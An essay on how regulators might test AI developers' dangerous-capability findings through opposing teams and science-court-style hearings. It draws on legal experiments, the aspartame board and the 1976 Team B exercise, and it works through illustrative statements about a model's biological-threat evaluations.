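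Advocates searched harder than neutral attorneys only when the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, advocates bought about 26 each, compared with about 20 for neutral attorneys. With 50% or 75% in their favour, there was no reliable difference. The number of different facts reaching the judge was much the same under every arrangement, between 18 and 20, but the mixture of facts changed.

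| Share of discovered facts favouring side A | Share presented by two neutral attorneys | Share presented by an advocate for A and a neutral attorney | Share presented by two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | about 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | about 88% | about 64% |

In AI today, a developer defends its finding and an evaluator tries to be fair, which most resembles pairing an advocate with a neutral attorney. That pairing tilted the evidence towards the advocate's side every time, while two advocates tilted it towards whichever side had the weaker case. This second tilt distorts the evidence unless the discovered facts are unrepresentative, in which case it is a correction. There's some reason to expect a correction in capability testing, because weak elicitation makes the early evidence too reassuring.

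The experiment can't show how large that correction should be, because the students bought ready-made facts at equal prices and no judge decided the case. Theory doesn't give the answer either. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compared an adversarial judge, who weighs the most favourable evidence from each side, with a neutral investigator, who averages all the evidence, and found that neither is always better.

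An opposing team also has to get people to reconsider. Two ways to attempt this are devil's advocacy, in which someone has the job of attacking a plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of the experiments on both in 1990. Valacich and Schwenk reported in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups had performed better with either technique than with expert advice that involved no conflict.

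Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a researcher's account of an experiment in which people discussed compensation for an injury by computer, believing they were in groups of four. All the participants favoured a low award. In one version, a group member sincerely argued for a high award, and in another the same member made identical arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting their existing view.

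Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew believed the assigned argument, one it knew did not, and one whose belief it did not know. After eight rounds on a management problem, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. The script was the same throughout, so asking for the criticism was enough to lose the benefit. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, similarly found among 201 employees and managers that real disagreement within three-person groups did more than devil's advocacy to stop them from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

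These results favour appointing people who doubted the finding before anyone hired them, but they measure how listeners think, not whether the final decision was right. If a team gets a model to complete a dangerous task, that is evidence regardless of what the team believed beforehand. Sincerity should matter more in disputes over interpretation, such as what the crop-disease exercise implied about replacing specialists.

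Sincere doubters have a drawback as well. In *Opinions as Incentives* (2007), Che and Kartik found that an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision-maker's has more reason to gather information but reveals less of it. A regulator should therefore require the team to hand over everything, including failed attempts to show danger. The team's members should also not all come from one camp, as Team B's did.

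### How much an alarm should count

Suppose a regulator thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance a new model is above the threshold. The developer's test misses 40% of models above the threshold and passes every model below it. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are above the threshold, and the test passes 80 of those along with the 800 below it. After a pass, the probability that the model is above the threshold is therefore 80 in 880, or 9.1%.

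An opposing team now examines the 880 models that passed and raises an alarm on 40 of the 80 dangerous ones. If it also raises alarms on 30% of the 800 safe models, it produces 240 false alarms, and the probability that an alarm is right is 40 in 280, or 14.3%. If it raises alarms on only 5% of the safe models, it produces 40 false alarms, and the probability is 50%. The regulator can get the same results by multiplying the odds that a model that passed is dangerous, 1 to 10, by the team's catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Dividing 0.5 by 0.3 gives final odds of 1 to 6, while dividing 0.5 by 0.05 gives even odds.

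Both teams catch dangerous models equally well, so the whole difference comes from how often they object to safe ones. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. A false alarm is unlikely if the team gets the model to perform at the threshold, but false alarms will be common if the team only finds flaws in the developer's test, since developers also run flawed tests on safe models (the survey about Opus 4.6 is probably an example). A regulator could estimate a team's false-alarm rate by mixing in some findings on older models that it has good reason to think are safe.

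The calculation assumes that the team's chance of catching a dangerous model does not depend on whether the developer's test missed it. (Kartik and colleagues similarly assume that the two experts' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed.) The calculation's assumption will often be wrong. A team that uses the developer's threat model, stand-in tasks and weakened version of the model will tend to miss what the developer missed. Suppose the team still catches 100 of the 200 dangerous models overall, but 80 of those 100 are among the 120 that the test had already caught. It then catches only 20 of the 80 that passed, or 25%.

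| Missed models that the team catches | Safe models that set off an alarm | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 30% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 25% | 5% | 33.3% | 7.3% |

In the third row, an alarm should make the regulator slightly less worried than it was after the pass, which is an absurd basis for policy. Shared blind spots also make silence less reassuring. A team could instead catch the same 100 models overall but use different methods and so find 60 of the 80 that had passed. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm from that team would raise the probability that a model is dangerous to 60%. A team's overall record on dangerous models is therefore a less important reason to choose it than its ability to find the ones that this developer's test would miss.

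### When a review is worth its cost

If errors are independent, 880 reviews catch 40 dangerous models, or one for every 22 reviews. Each catch comes with six needless delays if the team's false-alarm rate is 30%, and one if it is 5%. Let *L* be the loss avoided by a catch, *D* the cost of a needless delay and *R* the cost of a review. The team with the 30% rate is worth hiring if *L* exceeds 22*R* + 6*D*, and the team with the 5% rate if *L* exceeds 22*R* + *D*. Both conditions assume that the regulator acts on every alarm. A regulator that delays a release only when the probability of danger exceeds 20% would ignore alarms from the team with the 30% rate, so it would gain nothing by paying for that team's reviews.

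Few regulators will have such neat figures, but they can ask four questions before commissioning a review.

1. Could the result change what happens? A review is worth less if the developer will apply the stronger safeguards anyway, or if nobody can delay the release.
2. Can the team produce its own evidence, or does it at least know enough to ask for the right documents? If only the developer can reach the decisive facts, a neutral investigator with power to demand them is the better choice.
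3. Will the team look somewhere the developer's test did not? Repeating the same test mostly repeats its mistakes.
4. Can somebody other than the two sides check the team's objections? Without such a check, the regulator can't tell a team with a 5% false-alarm rate from one with a 30% rate.

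## Stating a question of fact and hearing it: the science court

Opposing experts can argue for years without establishing what they disagree about. Mazur's *The Science Court* (1993) described scientists in New York State who disputed whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines were a health hazard. The two sides had testified at the same hearings but had almost no direct contact in three years, and one side turned out to have misunderstood the other's position. The science court was a plan to prevent this. Each side would write down its factual claims, the two sides would identify the claims they actually disagreed about, and scientists with no stake in the dispute would rule on those.

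### From a journal article to a presidential task force

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist at the Avco-Everett laboratories, proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in the journal *Science* in 1967. He was worried about what he called mixed decisions, which are partly scientific and partly political or moral, and which governments often have to make before scientists agree. Governments usually asked an advisory committee, but Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), a legal history of the proposal, his institution would consider the scientific part of a decision separately from the rest, nobody would be both advocate and judge, and the judges would publish their conclusions. Few people took notice, and Kantrowitz tried again in 1975, adding cross-examination and a standing group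 of distinguished people who would devote themselves to judging.

Mazur, a sociologist, had independently published a similar idea in 1973. In 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force on the proposal, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. In its interim report, *Science Court Experiment* (1976), the task force said it had "no illusions" that the procedure would arrive at the truth, but expected it to give urgent policy decisions a defensible technical basis (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*). About 250 people attended a meeting on the report at Leesburg, Virginia, that September. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial.

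A journalist had called the plan the "science court" in February 1976, and critics were soon writing about a supreme court of science. Kantrowitz never liked the label, and Mazur thought it had caused trouble almost from the start.

### How a hearing would have run

*Can Government Deal with Science?* (Martin, 1979) uses the example of a government deciding whether to ban the sweetener saccharin. The organisers would first choose an issue and reduce it to its factual part. A science court could decide whether saccharin causes cancer in people and, if so, to what degree and in what circumstances, but it could not recommend a ban.

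Each side would then need a case manager. The task force suggested that the court invite proposals from interested groups and choose the managers much as a government chooses contractors. It wanted the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, to pay for the first case. In a review of a capability finding, the developer would be the obvious choice to run one side, and an opposing team would have to compete to run the other.

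The judges would be established experts in fields close to the disputed one. In a dispute over saccharin, the court might choose someone who studied how radiation causes cancer but had never worked on sweeteners. The task force ruled out researchers in the disputed area and anyone biased toward one side. A separate referee, probably a scientist advised by a lawyer, would keep order.

Next, each side would submit a numbered list of factual statements, and the other would accept or challenge each one. The accepted statements would form an agreed list before anyone argued in front of a judge. Mazur considered this list the task force's most important addition to the earlier plans.

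He later tried this step on the power line dispute. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who believed the fields were hazardous, sent him their factual claims. He passed these to scientists on the other side, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote them, and their opponents generally thought the new version stated the dispute much better. Similar challenges and rewriting would improve some claims in AI developers' reports. For example, an opposing team could challenge Anthropic's phrase "even with persistent effort" as untestable until the company said how many people had tried to overcome Claude Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, for how long, and with what tools.

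Only the challenged statements would go to a public hearing, where each case manager could cross-examine the other side. Martin, a law professor, thought cross-examination was the legal system's best tool for finding the truth. He was frustrated by reading two scholarly discussions that reached opposite conclusions without answering each other's arguments. He was content for the questioning to be written and informal.

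Finally, the judges would publish a report listing the agreed statements, their findings on the contested ones, and any statements that lacked enough evidence for a finding. They could suggest research to fill the gaps, but would say nothing about what the government should do.

### The objections

The critics attacked nearly every step. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in the choice of judges, because anyone competent to understand a technical dispute would probably already have firm views on it. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin also doubted that the court could find impartial judges. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, called adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, since it puts fairness and due process first. Barry Casper, a physicist at Carleton College, questioned whether the court needed judges. He thought the plan assumed that existing decision-makers could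 not weigh scientific facts. He also thought that involving the public earlier would make scientist-judges unnecessary.

Kantrowitz addressed the problem of bias with a rule that judges come from adjacent fields, but this is only a partial solution. A judge from a neighbouring field is less likely to have taken a side, but also less likely to notice when an advocate misdescribes a method. The task force relied on the other side's case manager to point out such errors, which is reasonable if the two sides are equally able.

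Other critics thought the court would be authoritarian. The biologist Barry Commoner said so before the Leesburg meeting, and people at the meeting asked how a less prominent scientist could challenge the court's rulings. Nelkin worried that readers would overlook the qualifications and treat the findings as definitive. The task force replied that the court would reduce experts' power. It borrowed Pascal's definition of tyranny, the extension of authority beyond competence, and argued that confining scientists to facts would stop them from imposing their values on others. Kantrowitz also wanted any scientist who advised the public on such facts to be ready to answer questions from expert opponents.

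That reply addresses scientists who claim too much, but readers can also overstate a panel's findings. If a panel found that a model had scored below a set threshold on a particular test, the developer might well announce that independent judges had cleared the model. Martin's remedy was to require the judges to label every uncertainty and quantify it where possible. In an earlier article, *The Proposed “Science Court”* (1977), he had supported Kantrowitz's science court model while suggesting refinements. By 1979 he thought a national court was suitable only for a few very important disputes, and that existing agencies would do better to borrow its procedures.

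### Can facts be separated from values?

Casper's main objection was that the court could not keep politics out by confining itself to facts, because someone has to choose which facts to ask about, and that choice generally depends on political and value judgements. He also thought that separating facts from values would be undesirable even if it were possible, because political and value considerations make the facts important.

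Mazur considered the objection "a red herring". He and Kantrowitz had run several small trials by 1993, including hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, in New York State, and on the feasibility of the "Star Wars" missile defence. They never had serious difficulty isolating the factual questions. People could ask whether the Love Canal chemicals had made residents ill without settling what the government should do for the residents or to the chemical industry. Mazur accepted that all human discourse involves some evaluation. He was concerned about people who favour a policy and, as a result, arrive at different "facts" from those who oppose it. A value that everybody in a dispute shares can stay in the statements without causing trouble.

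The trials are good evidence that opponents can draft statements that both sides accept as factual. Casper could still object that the list left out what mattered, even if every statement on it was factual. The conditions were also easy. The hearings were conducted like a university seminar, and no permit or product depended on them. Mazur ended his own power line trial before any judge had ruled on anything.

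Martin found values in a less obvious place, the assumptions built into technical models. A mathematical model of a reactor accident needs a number for every variable, including the ones nobody has measured. Whoever fills in the missing numbers is deciding how to proceed in ignorance, which is a policy decision, however technical it looks. Martin did not conclude that separating facts from values was hopeless, but he wanted any process that made such assumptions to include a clear statement of what they were and how they affected the certainty of the answer.

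The same thing happens in capability testing when a developer decides how many tokens a model may use. Nobody knows how many a future attacker will use, so the budget partly reflects which attackers the developer has chosen to guard against. A panel could still decide, as a matter of fact, what the model does with a given budget. Separating that factual question from the choice of attackers seems workable, provided somebody accountable to the public chooses the questions and everybody can see the assumptions.

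### The Minnesota power line

The best-known attempt to hold a science court concerned another power line. The political scientist Paul Wellstone told the Chicago radio station WFMT that the dispute began in June 1974, when a farmer in western Minnesota learned by accident that two electricity cooperatives planned to run a huge direct-current line across his land. The line was to carry power 427 miles from a coal-fired plant in North Dakota. According to the magazine Rain, the farmers first blocked it by persuading county commissioners to refuse zoning approval. A new state law then gave a state agency the final say over routes, and the farmers achieved little in the court hearings and official meetings that followed.

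Early in 1977 Minnesota's new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A small grant paid for a mediator, who tried to get the cooperatives and the protesters to agree to a procedure, but they never did. In the spring of 1978 Perpich rejected two suggestions, and the court never met.

The cooperatives had little reason to take part. The state had taken the decision away from the counties that opposed them, and construction went ahead during the dispute. A hearing on health effects could delay or discredit the line but could hardly improve the cooperatives' position. Mazur noticed that in every case he knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted a science court and the winning side had to be prodded into cooperating.

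The protesters' grievances were also a poor fit for a science court. Casper and Wellstone, colleagues at Carleton, interviewed farmers and concluded that health and safety were not their main reasons for protesting. Others disagreed, and Casper was not neutral, since he later ran for lieutenant governor on a campaign based on the dispute. But if Casper and Wellstone were right, a ruling on electromagnetic fields would have settled a question that mattered less to the farmers than who had the right to put a line across their land. This illustrates Casper's objection about the choice of questions.

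Supporters of the science court said it failed because the governor stepped in too late in the dispute. Critics said the failure showed that the idea would never work. Kantrowitz replied that nobody had tried the procedure in Minnesota. In his view, the mere threat of a science court had brought people together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said that the US energy research agency had used the procedure successfully to compare designs for fusion reactors. He was not a disinterested witness, but he was right that a court that never sat can't show how well such courts decide, although it does show that a voluntary one may never sit.

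### The aspartame board

The US Food and Drug Administration came closer to holding a real science court. For some of its decisions, it offered objectors a hearing before a Public Board of Inquiry, made up of three outside scientists, instead of an administrative law judge. The first board considered aspartame, a sweetener made by G.D. Searle.

The FDA approved aspartame for dry foods in July 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied the effects of certain amino acids on animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected and later agreed to a board. The hearing did not take place until January 1980, largely because doubts about Searle's research led the FDA to have its animal studies audited first. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) gives the questions that the board had to answer. In substance, they were:

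1. Does eating aspartame, alone or with the amino acid glutamate, pose a risk of contributing to mental retardation, brain damage or undesirable hormonal effects?
2. May aspartame cause brain tumours in rats?
3. Given those answers, should the FDA allow aspartame in food or withdraw its approval, and what conditions and labels should apply if it is allowed?

Kantrowitz would have struck out the last question, which asks scientists to make the policy decision.

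Olney and Turner, Searle, and the FDA's food-safety staff each nominated five people for the board, and the acting commissioner chose one from each list. The chairman, the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta, came from the FDA staff's list, the pathologist Peter Lampert from Olney and Turner's, and the nutritional biochemist Vernon Young from Searle's. In October 1980 the board found that aspartame would not increase the risk of brain damage, but that the evidence did not rule out brain tumours. It revoked the approval until Searle had done more tests. UPI (1987) reported the vote as 3–0, so Searle's nominee also voted against the company.

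The question about brain damage was loosely worded, but the board turned it into a comparison of numbers. One comparison concerned phenylalanine, one of aspartame's two main components, which can harm the brain if its level in the blood stays too high. The board put the danger level at 100 micromoles per decilitre for most people and 50 for pregnant women. When adults took in one sitting about as much aspartame as the heaviest consumers were expected to eat in a day, their level rose from 6 to 11. The board, the commissioner and the reviewer who advised the commissioner on the issue all agreed that such consumption would not cause brain damage, although Olney still wanted studies of children who consumed aspartame and glutamate together.

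The tumour question involved no such margin, because the FDA generally treats a food additive as unsafe if it causes cancer at any dose. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the results of the rat study at the centre of the dispute.

| Group | Rats | Brain tumours | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aspartame | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
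| Second dose | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| Highest dose | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The rates go up and down as the dose rises. The board merged the two lower doses and the two higher ones, which gave rates of roughly 3% and 4% and made it look as if more aspartame meant more tumours. The FDA's food-safety staff objected that scientists should analyse a study as designed unless they have a good reason not to, because repeated regrouping will eventually produce a false pattern. The board also believed that two of the rats with tumours had died alarmingly early, at 8 and 16 weeks of age, but they had died at about 69 and 76 weeks.

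The parties also disagreed about a tumour in a rat that died at 12 weeks. It was of a type that usually starts in embryonic tissue, and the rat had eaten aspartame for only eight weeks. The staff thought aspartame had probably not caused it, while the board thought it might have. The board discounted a second study because 3.5% of the rats that ate no aspartame had developed brain tumours, a rate it called "bizarre". The staff answered that other research had found natural rates of 2% or 3% in the same strain of rat.

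In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, reversed the board on tumours and approved aspartame. He accepted the staff's criticisms and found a "reasonable certainty" that aspartame did not cause brain tumours. His advisers agreed that the board had made mistakes, but three of the five who examined the tumour evidence did not think Searle's studies had conclusively shown aspartame to be safe. UPI reported that one of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, had called the tumour data "worrisome" in a memo.

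The statisticians also objected that Searle's studies were too small. They calculated that the studies had only a 27.9% chance of detecting a 5% increase in the tumour rate. A 90% chance would have required 320 animals of each sex at each dose, and the disputed study had 40. Capability tests can have the same weakness, because a few short attempts can miss what a model is able to do. Two other advisers, a pathologist and a cancer specialist, replied that the very large doses in Searle's studies made up for the small number of animals. The top dose was 300 to 400 times the daily amount that the FDA then considered acceptable for people.

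This dispute was partly factual, and the board had made factual errors, but correcting them does not settle it. If aspartame had no effect and the 13 tumours fell at random among the 440 rats, the 120 that ate none would get at most one tumour about 9% of the time. Excluding the disputed tumour raises this to about 12%. This simple calculation ignores dose and age at death. Olney and Hayes could both have accepted those figures and still disagreed about whether they left a reasonable certainty of safety. The law put the burden of proof on Searle, and Hayes acknowledged in his decision that evidence can fall into a grey area, where it proves an additive neither safe nor unsafe. How large that area should be is a value judgement, which neither the board's questions nor the legal standard separated from the facts.

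Hayes also cited a new Japanese study to support his conclusion. Searle had submitted it after the board's decision, and Hayes acknowledged in his own decision that the parties to the hearing had not critiqued it. He wrote that the other evidence was sufficient without it. Even so, citing the study was a poor way to end a procedure designed to expose evidence to challenge. GAO did not judge the science, but it found no sign that anyone had pressured Hayes to approve aspartame and concluded that the FDA had followed its required process.

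A stricter version of Kantrowitz's procedure would probably have caught the mistake about the rats' ages. If the board had circulated its factual findings in draft, as a list for the parties to accept or challenge, the FDA's staff could have checked the dates before the board relied on them. Instead, the staff checked them only in their formal objections to the finished decision. The wording of the tumour question also did harm, because a careful scientist with weak evidence has to say yes when asked whether aspartame "may" cause tumours.

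The board had also refused to consider how well Searle had carried out its studies, although Turner wanted it to. The objectors produced a photograph of animal feed containing large chunks of the test substance, which suggested that the rats might have eaten around them. The board said that its job was to interpret the data and that the audits had dealt with the studies' conduct. Hayes later noted that the feed in the photograph had been made for a stability test and never given to the rats. The terms of reference for reviewing a capability finding should specify whether the opposing team may question how the developer ran its tests, because objections to elicitation are objections to how the tests were run.

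### Why no standing court followed

Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president in January 1977, within days of the scientific leaders' endorsement. Carter had supported the general idea during the campaign, but his administration had other priorities and the planned federal trial never happened. Kantrowitz said that politicians and their scientific advisers paid lip service to new procedures but would not help create an institution that might be hard to control. He found that elected officials did not want to limit their freedom to state the scientific facts as they liked. A 1993 federal report on regulation, issued under Vice President Al Gore, instead attributed the idea's decline largely to doubts that anyone could separate scientific issues from policy. Mazur added that by the 1990s environmental groups had become established Washington organisations, so technical disputes seemed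 more orderly and fewer people saw a need for anything as radical as a new court.

The FDA used its board only once more, in 1983, to consider the contraceptive Depo-Provera. ACUS's *Hearing Procedures for the Resolution of Scientific Issues* (1985), a statement by a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, was fairly encouraging about the experiment. It cited a study that attributed much of the cost and delay to management problems the FDA could fix. Its recommendations included appointing the chair at the start, giving the members more administrative help, and separating scientific questions from policy as far as possible. It also suggested that other agencies try something similar.

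The law is the main reason the aspartame board met and the Minnesota court did not. Searle could not sell aspartame without the FDA's approval, so it had to win the argument about safety in some forum. The Minnesota cooperatives could keep building without a hearing. AI developers in California are more like the cooperatives, since Senate Bill 53 does not require them to win an argument about safety before a release. A developer with a favourable finding of its own has little to gain from a hearing. Field argued more generally that people who benefit from the status quo usually will not bargain unless they face a possible loss, and that a process without coercive power may suffer as a result.

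Mazur, however, concluded from his trials that a science court could do without judges. The few statements that remained in dispute always proved impossible to settle, usually for lack of data, so judges would only have reported that nobody knew. A referee could instead help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about, and policy-makers could work from that. Field was less sure, and thought a third party with the power to declare the facts inadequate might be critical.

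For capability findings, Field has the better argument. If the evidence does not show whether a model is below a threshold, the regulator needs someone other than the opposing team to say so, because the developer's conclusion depends on that evidence. The missing data are also easier to get than they were for power lines, where scientists would have needed years of research to learn whether the lines harm people. A panel that wants to know how a model performs with a larger budget can order more attempts and often have the answer within days.

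### Rewriting "Is this model dangerous?"

A science court could not rule on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 is dangerous, because "dangerous" combines what the model can do, who might use it, what other obstacles they would face and how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's narrower claim, that the model is below the CB-2 threshold, is better, but it is a negative claim and so is hard to prove. Mazur (1981) illustrated this problem with the claim that apple juice is harmful. To reject that claim, judges would need evidence that apple juice has no effect on any conceivable form of illness or death, which is almost impossible to get. Defenders of apple juice can say only that they looked for certain harms and did not find them.

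The solution is to write statements about what happens under stated conditions. A good statement specifies the model version, the budget, the comparison and the result that would make it true. The parties agree to all of this before anyone runs the test. The four statements below draw on the tests Anthropic described for Mythos 5.1, but their figures are illustrative.

| Statement | What would settle it | Value judgement that remains |
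|---|---|---|
| 1. With 50 million tokens per attempt, the helpful-only model beats the best human participant on the RNA prediction task in at least two of eight attempts. | Running the eight attempts on sequences the model has not seen | Which attackers, with what resources, the public should be protected against |
| 2. With ten times that budget, the model's average score rises by less than 5%. | Running the task again at the higher budget | How small an improvement justifies ending the search for hidden ability |
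| 3. When teams use the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, teams without a specialist score at least 90% as high on average as teams with one. | Repeating the exercise with thirty teams instead of five, and graders who do not know who is on each team | How close a substitute must come to a specialist before it counts as one |
| 4. A shortage of leading specialists has stopped well-resourced weapons programmes more often than a shortage of laboratory skill. | Histories of past programmes and testimony from people who study them | What to assume if the evidence is too thin to tell |

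An opposing team would propose the first and third statements, and the developer the other two. Each side would challenge the other's wording before any judge saw it. Anthropic might object that 50 million tokens is more than a realistic attacker would use on one attempt, or that planning a defence against a crop disease is a poor guide to designing a weapon. The opposing team might object that an average can level off while the best attempts keep improving, and ask for a separate statement about those attempts. Several of these objections would lead to better statements, as objections did when Becker and Marino rewrote their claims about power lines.

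Some of the statements are easier to decide than others. Anyone with access to the model could quickly settle the two about the RNA task. The one about crop disease would take months and a lot of specialists' time, and the result might be so close to 90% that the judges could make no finding. The one about past programmes may be undecidable, since the best evidence is probably secret and there have been few programmes to count. It is still worth including because it is the assumption on which the CB-2 threat model depends. If the judges reported publicly that they could make no finding on it, a regulator would have a better idea of how far to rely on the threat model.

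Casper's objection applies to this list too. All four statements concern biological weapons because Anthropic's threshold does, and someone worried about another danger would want different statements. The regulator should therefore choose the subjects publicly, after hearing from people outside the dispute, and leave only the wording to the two sides.

Suppose the judges find the first statement true (the model has beaten the best human participant) and the second false (its scores are still climbing), and can make no finding on the other two. If the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, as food-additive law put it on Searle, the regulator would have to treat the below-threshold finding as unproven. If the law requires proof of danger before anyone can hold back a model, the release could go ahead on the same report. Legislators should settle the burden of proof before the hearing,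 because afterwards everyone will know which side it favours.

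## Choosing the opposing team: the 1976 Team B exercise

Careful wording does little good if the people arguing one side chose their answer before seeing the evidence. In 1976 the US government let three groups of experts examine the secret data behind its yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Two groups examined technical questions about missile accuracy and air defence, and the third assessed what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) credited the technical groups with useful work but found that the choice of members had predetermined the third group's conclusion.

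### Who wanted a second estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) gives the US president and senior officials the intelligence agencies' judgement on an important question. In the 1970s the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, issued these estimates. The estimate of Soviet intercontinental forces came out every year. According to the notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, contributors to the 1975 edition included the CIA, the National Security Agency, the State and Defense Departments and the three armed services. Any agency could record its dissent. Senator Gary Hart, a member of the Senate committee, wrote that the estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending.

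The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1974), a panel of prominent outsiders, had told President Nixon it disagreed with a statement in an earlier edition of the estimate. The Soviet arsenal had grown steadily for a decade, and the board believed the estimates understated its progress. In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine the estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed.

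George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of the estimates, was wary of the board's approach. In the CIA's *PFIAB Study* (1976), a memo to colleagues, he quoted the board's view that the correctness of a technical judgement was "less significant" than whether the estimate showed a busy decision maker the range of possible threats. Carver thought the board wanted a list of every unpleasant thing the Soviets might do, with no indication of how likely each one was. He believed that the country couldn't afford to guard against all of them, and that a president would have no way to tell which expert to believe. Still, he considered several of the board's proposals worth trying, and he drafted the letter that set the rules.

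### The rules

The board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, sent Bush twelve ground rules. In outline, they set up this procedure:

1. The agencies would write the 1976 estimate as usual. For the exercise, its authors became the "A Team".
2. A separate B team would study each of three questions, with access to all the information the A Team had, and would finish its draft at the same time.
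3. The teams would exchange drafts and meet. Each had to defend its use of evidence before equally expert opponents, and nobody was to seek a compromise.
4. Both sides could revise their drafts, and each would then write comments on the other's.
5. The heads of the intelligence agencies would hear both sides, again without trying to reach agreement.
6. The director would issue the official estimate. Selected readers would also get a volume containing the B teams' reports and both sides' comments.
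7. A panel of senior officials who used the estimates would review the experiment.

Most of this would suit a review of an AI developer's finding, but the rules set few conditions on who could serve. Members of a B team needed expert knowledge and a security clearance, and could not be working on the estimate. The rules did not require a mixture of opinions. The letter also described the third question only as "Soviet strategic objectives", which could be interpreted in many ways.

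### Two technical teams and one on Soviet aims

The three teams shared their findings on September 9, 1976. Minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a file that covers several meetings, show that the technical teams were uncertain. Roland Herbst, speaking for the missile team, said that nobody could work out a missile's accuracy from its design, because accuracy depends on the quality of the guidance system. His team had no data on the guidance systems of two of the main new missiles, but it still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate assumed.

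The air-defence team had the opposite difficulty, with more data than it could evaluate in the time available. Two of its members, Charles Lerch and Jim Drake, thought that Soviet defences could stop most low-flying American bombers. Drake admitted that Soviet exercises emphasised low-altitude defence less than the team would have expected, but Lerch replied that the number of such exercises was rising. The evidence was thin, but the A Team could at least dispute it point by point. The Senate committee found "mutual give-and-take" on the technical questions and called those results the most rewarding of the exercise.

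"Team B" usually refers to the third group, led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes. It included the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, and Paul Wolfowitz of the government's arms control agency. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the members were "deliberately selected" from experienced analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested.

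At their first meeting, on August 18, the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief" and agreed that the official estimate relied on unwarranted assumptions, for example that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The staff ordered the team's library of documents after that meeting, though some members already knew earlier estimates well and Graham had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency. Pipes remarked that the board had given the team no fixed mandate, and that perhaps this was just as well.

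A week later he told the team that it had two tasks. One was to see whether the data supported a different estimate of the threat and, if so, to argue for it as strongly as possible. The other was to criticise the methods behind the estimates. The Senate committee later complained that the team had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and the director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The minutes suggest that the board was partly responsible. In September Pipes reported that Robert Galvin, who headed the board's committee on the estimates, had approved both tasks and agreed that the team could also look into political pressure on the agencies.

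In its report, Team B mainly accused the intelligence agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Satellites and listening devices had shown the agencies what weapons the Soviets were building but not why. According to Team B, analysts assumed that Soviet leaders, like Americans, regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and so wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack and would rather spend the money on civilians. Team B concluded from Soviet doctrine and behaviour that the leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

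In private, the members disagreed on some points. When Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit, Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war. When Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviets might be concealing a missile capability, Jasper Welch, an Air Force general, said that they had little to gain from hiding it. The summary of the finished report mentions only one disagreement among the members, about whether rivalry between agencies had softened the estimates.

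### What the Senate committee found

The committee thought that outside review of the estimates was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical matters. But it found little give-and-take on Soviet objectives. The team represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and the officials in charge had monitored it fairly loosely.

The agencies also erred by sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. The exercise wrongly cast the agencies as "doves", although their analysts held a wide range of views. The committee thought the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful, so Team B had found a real gap.

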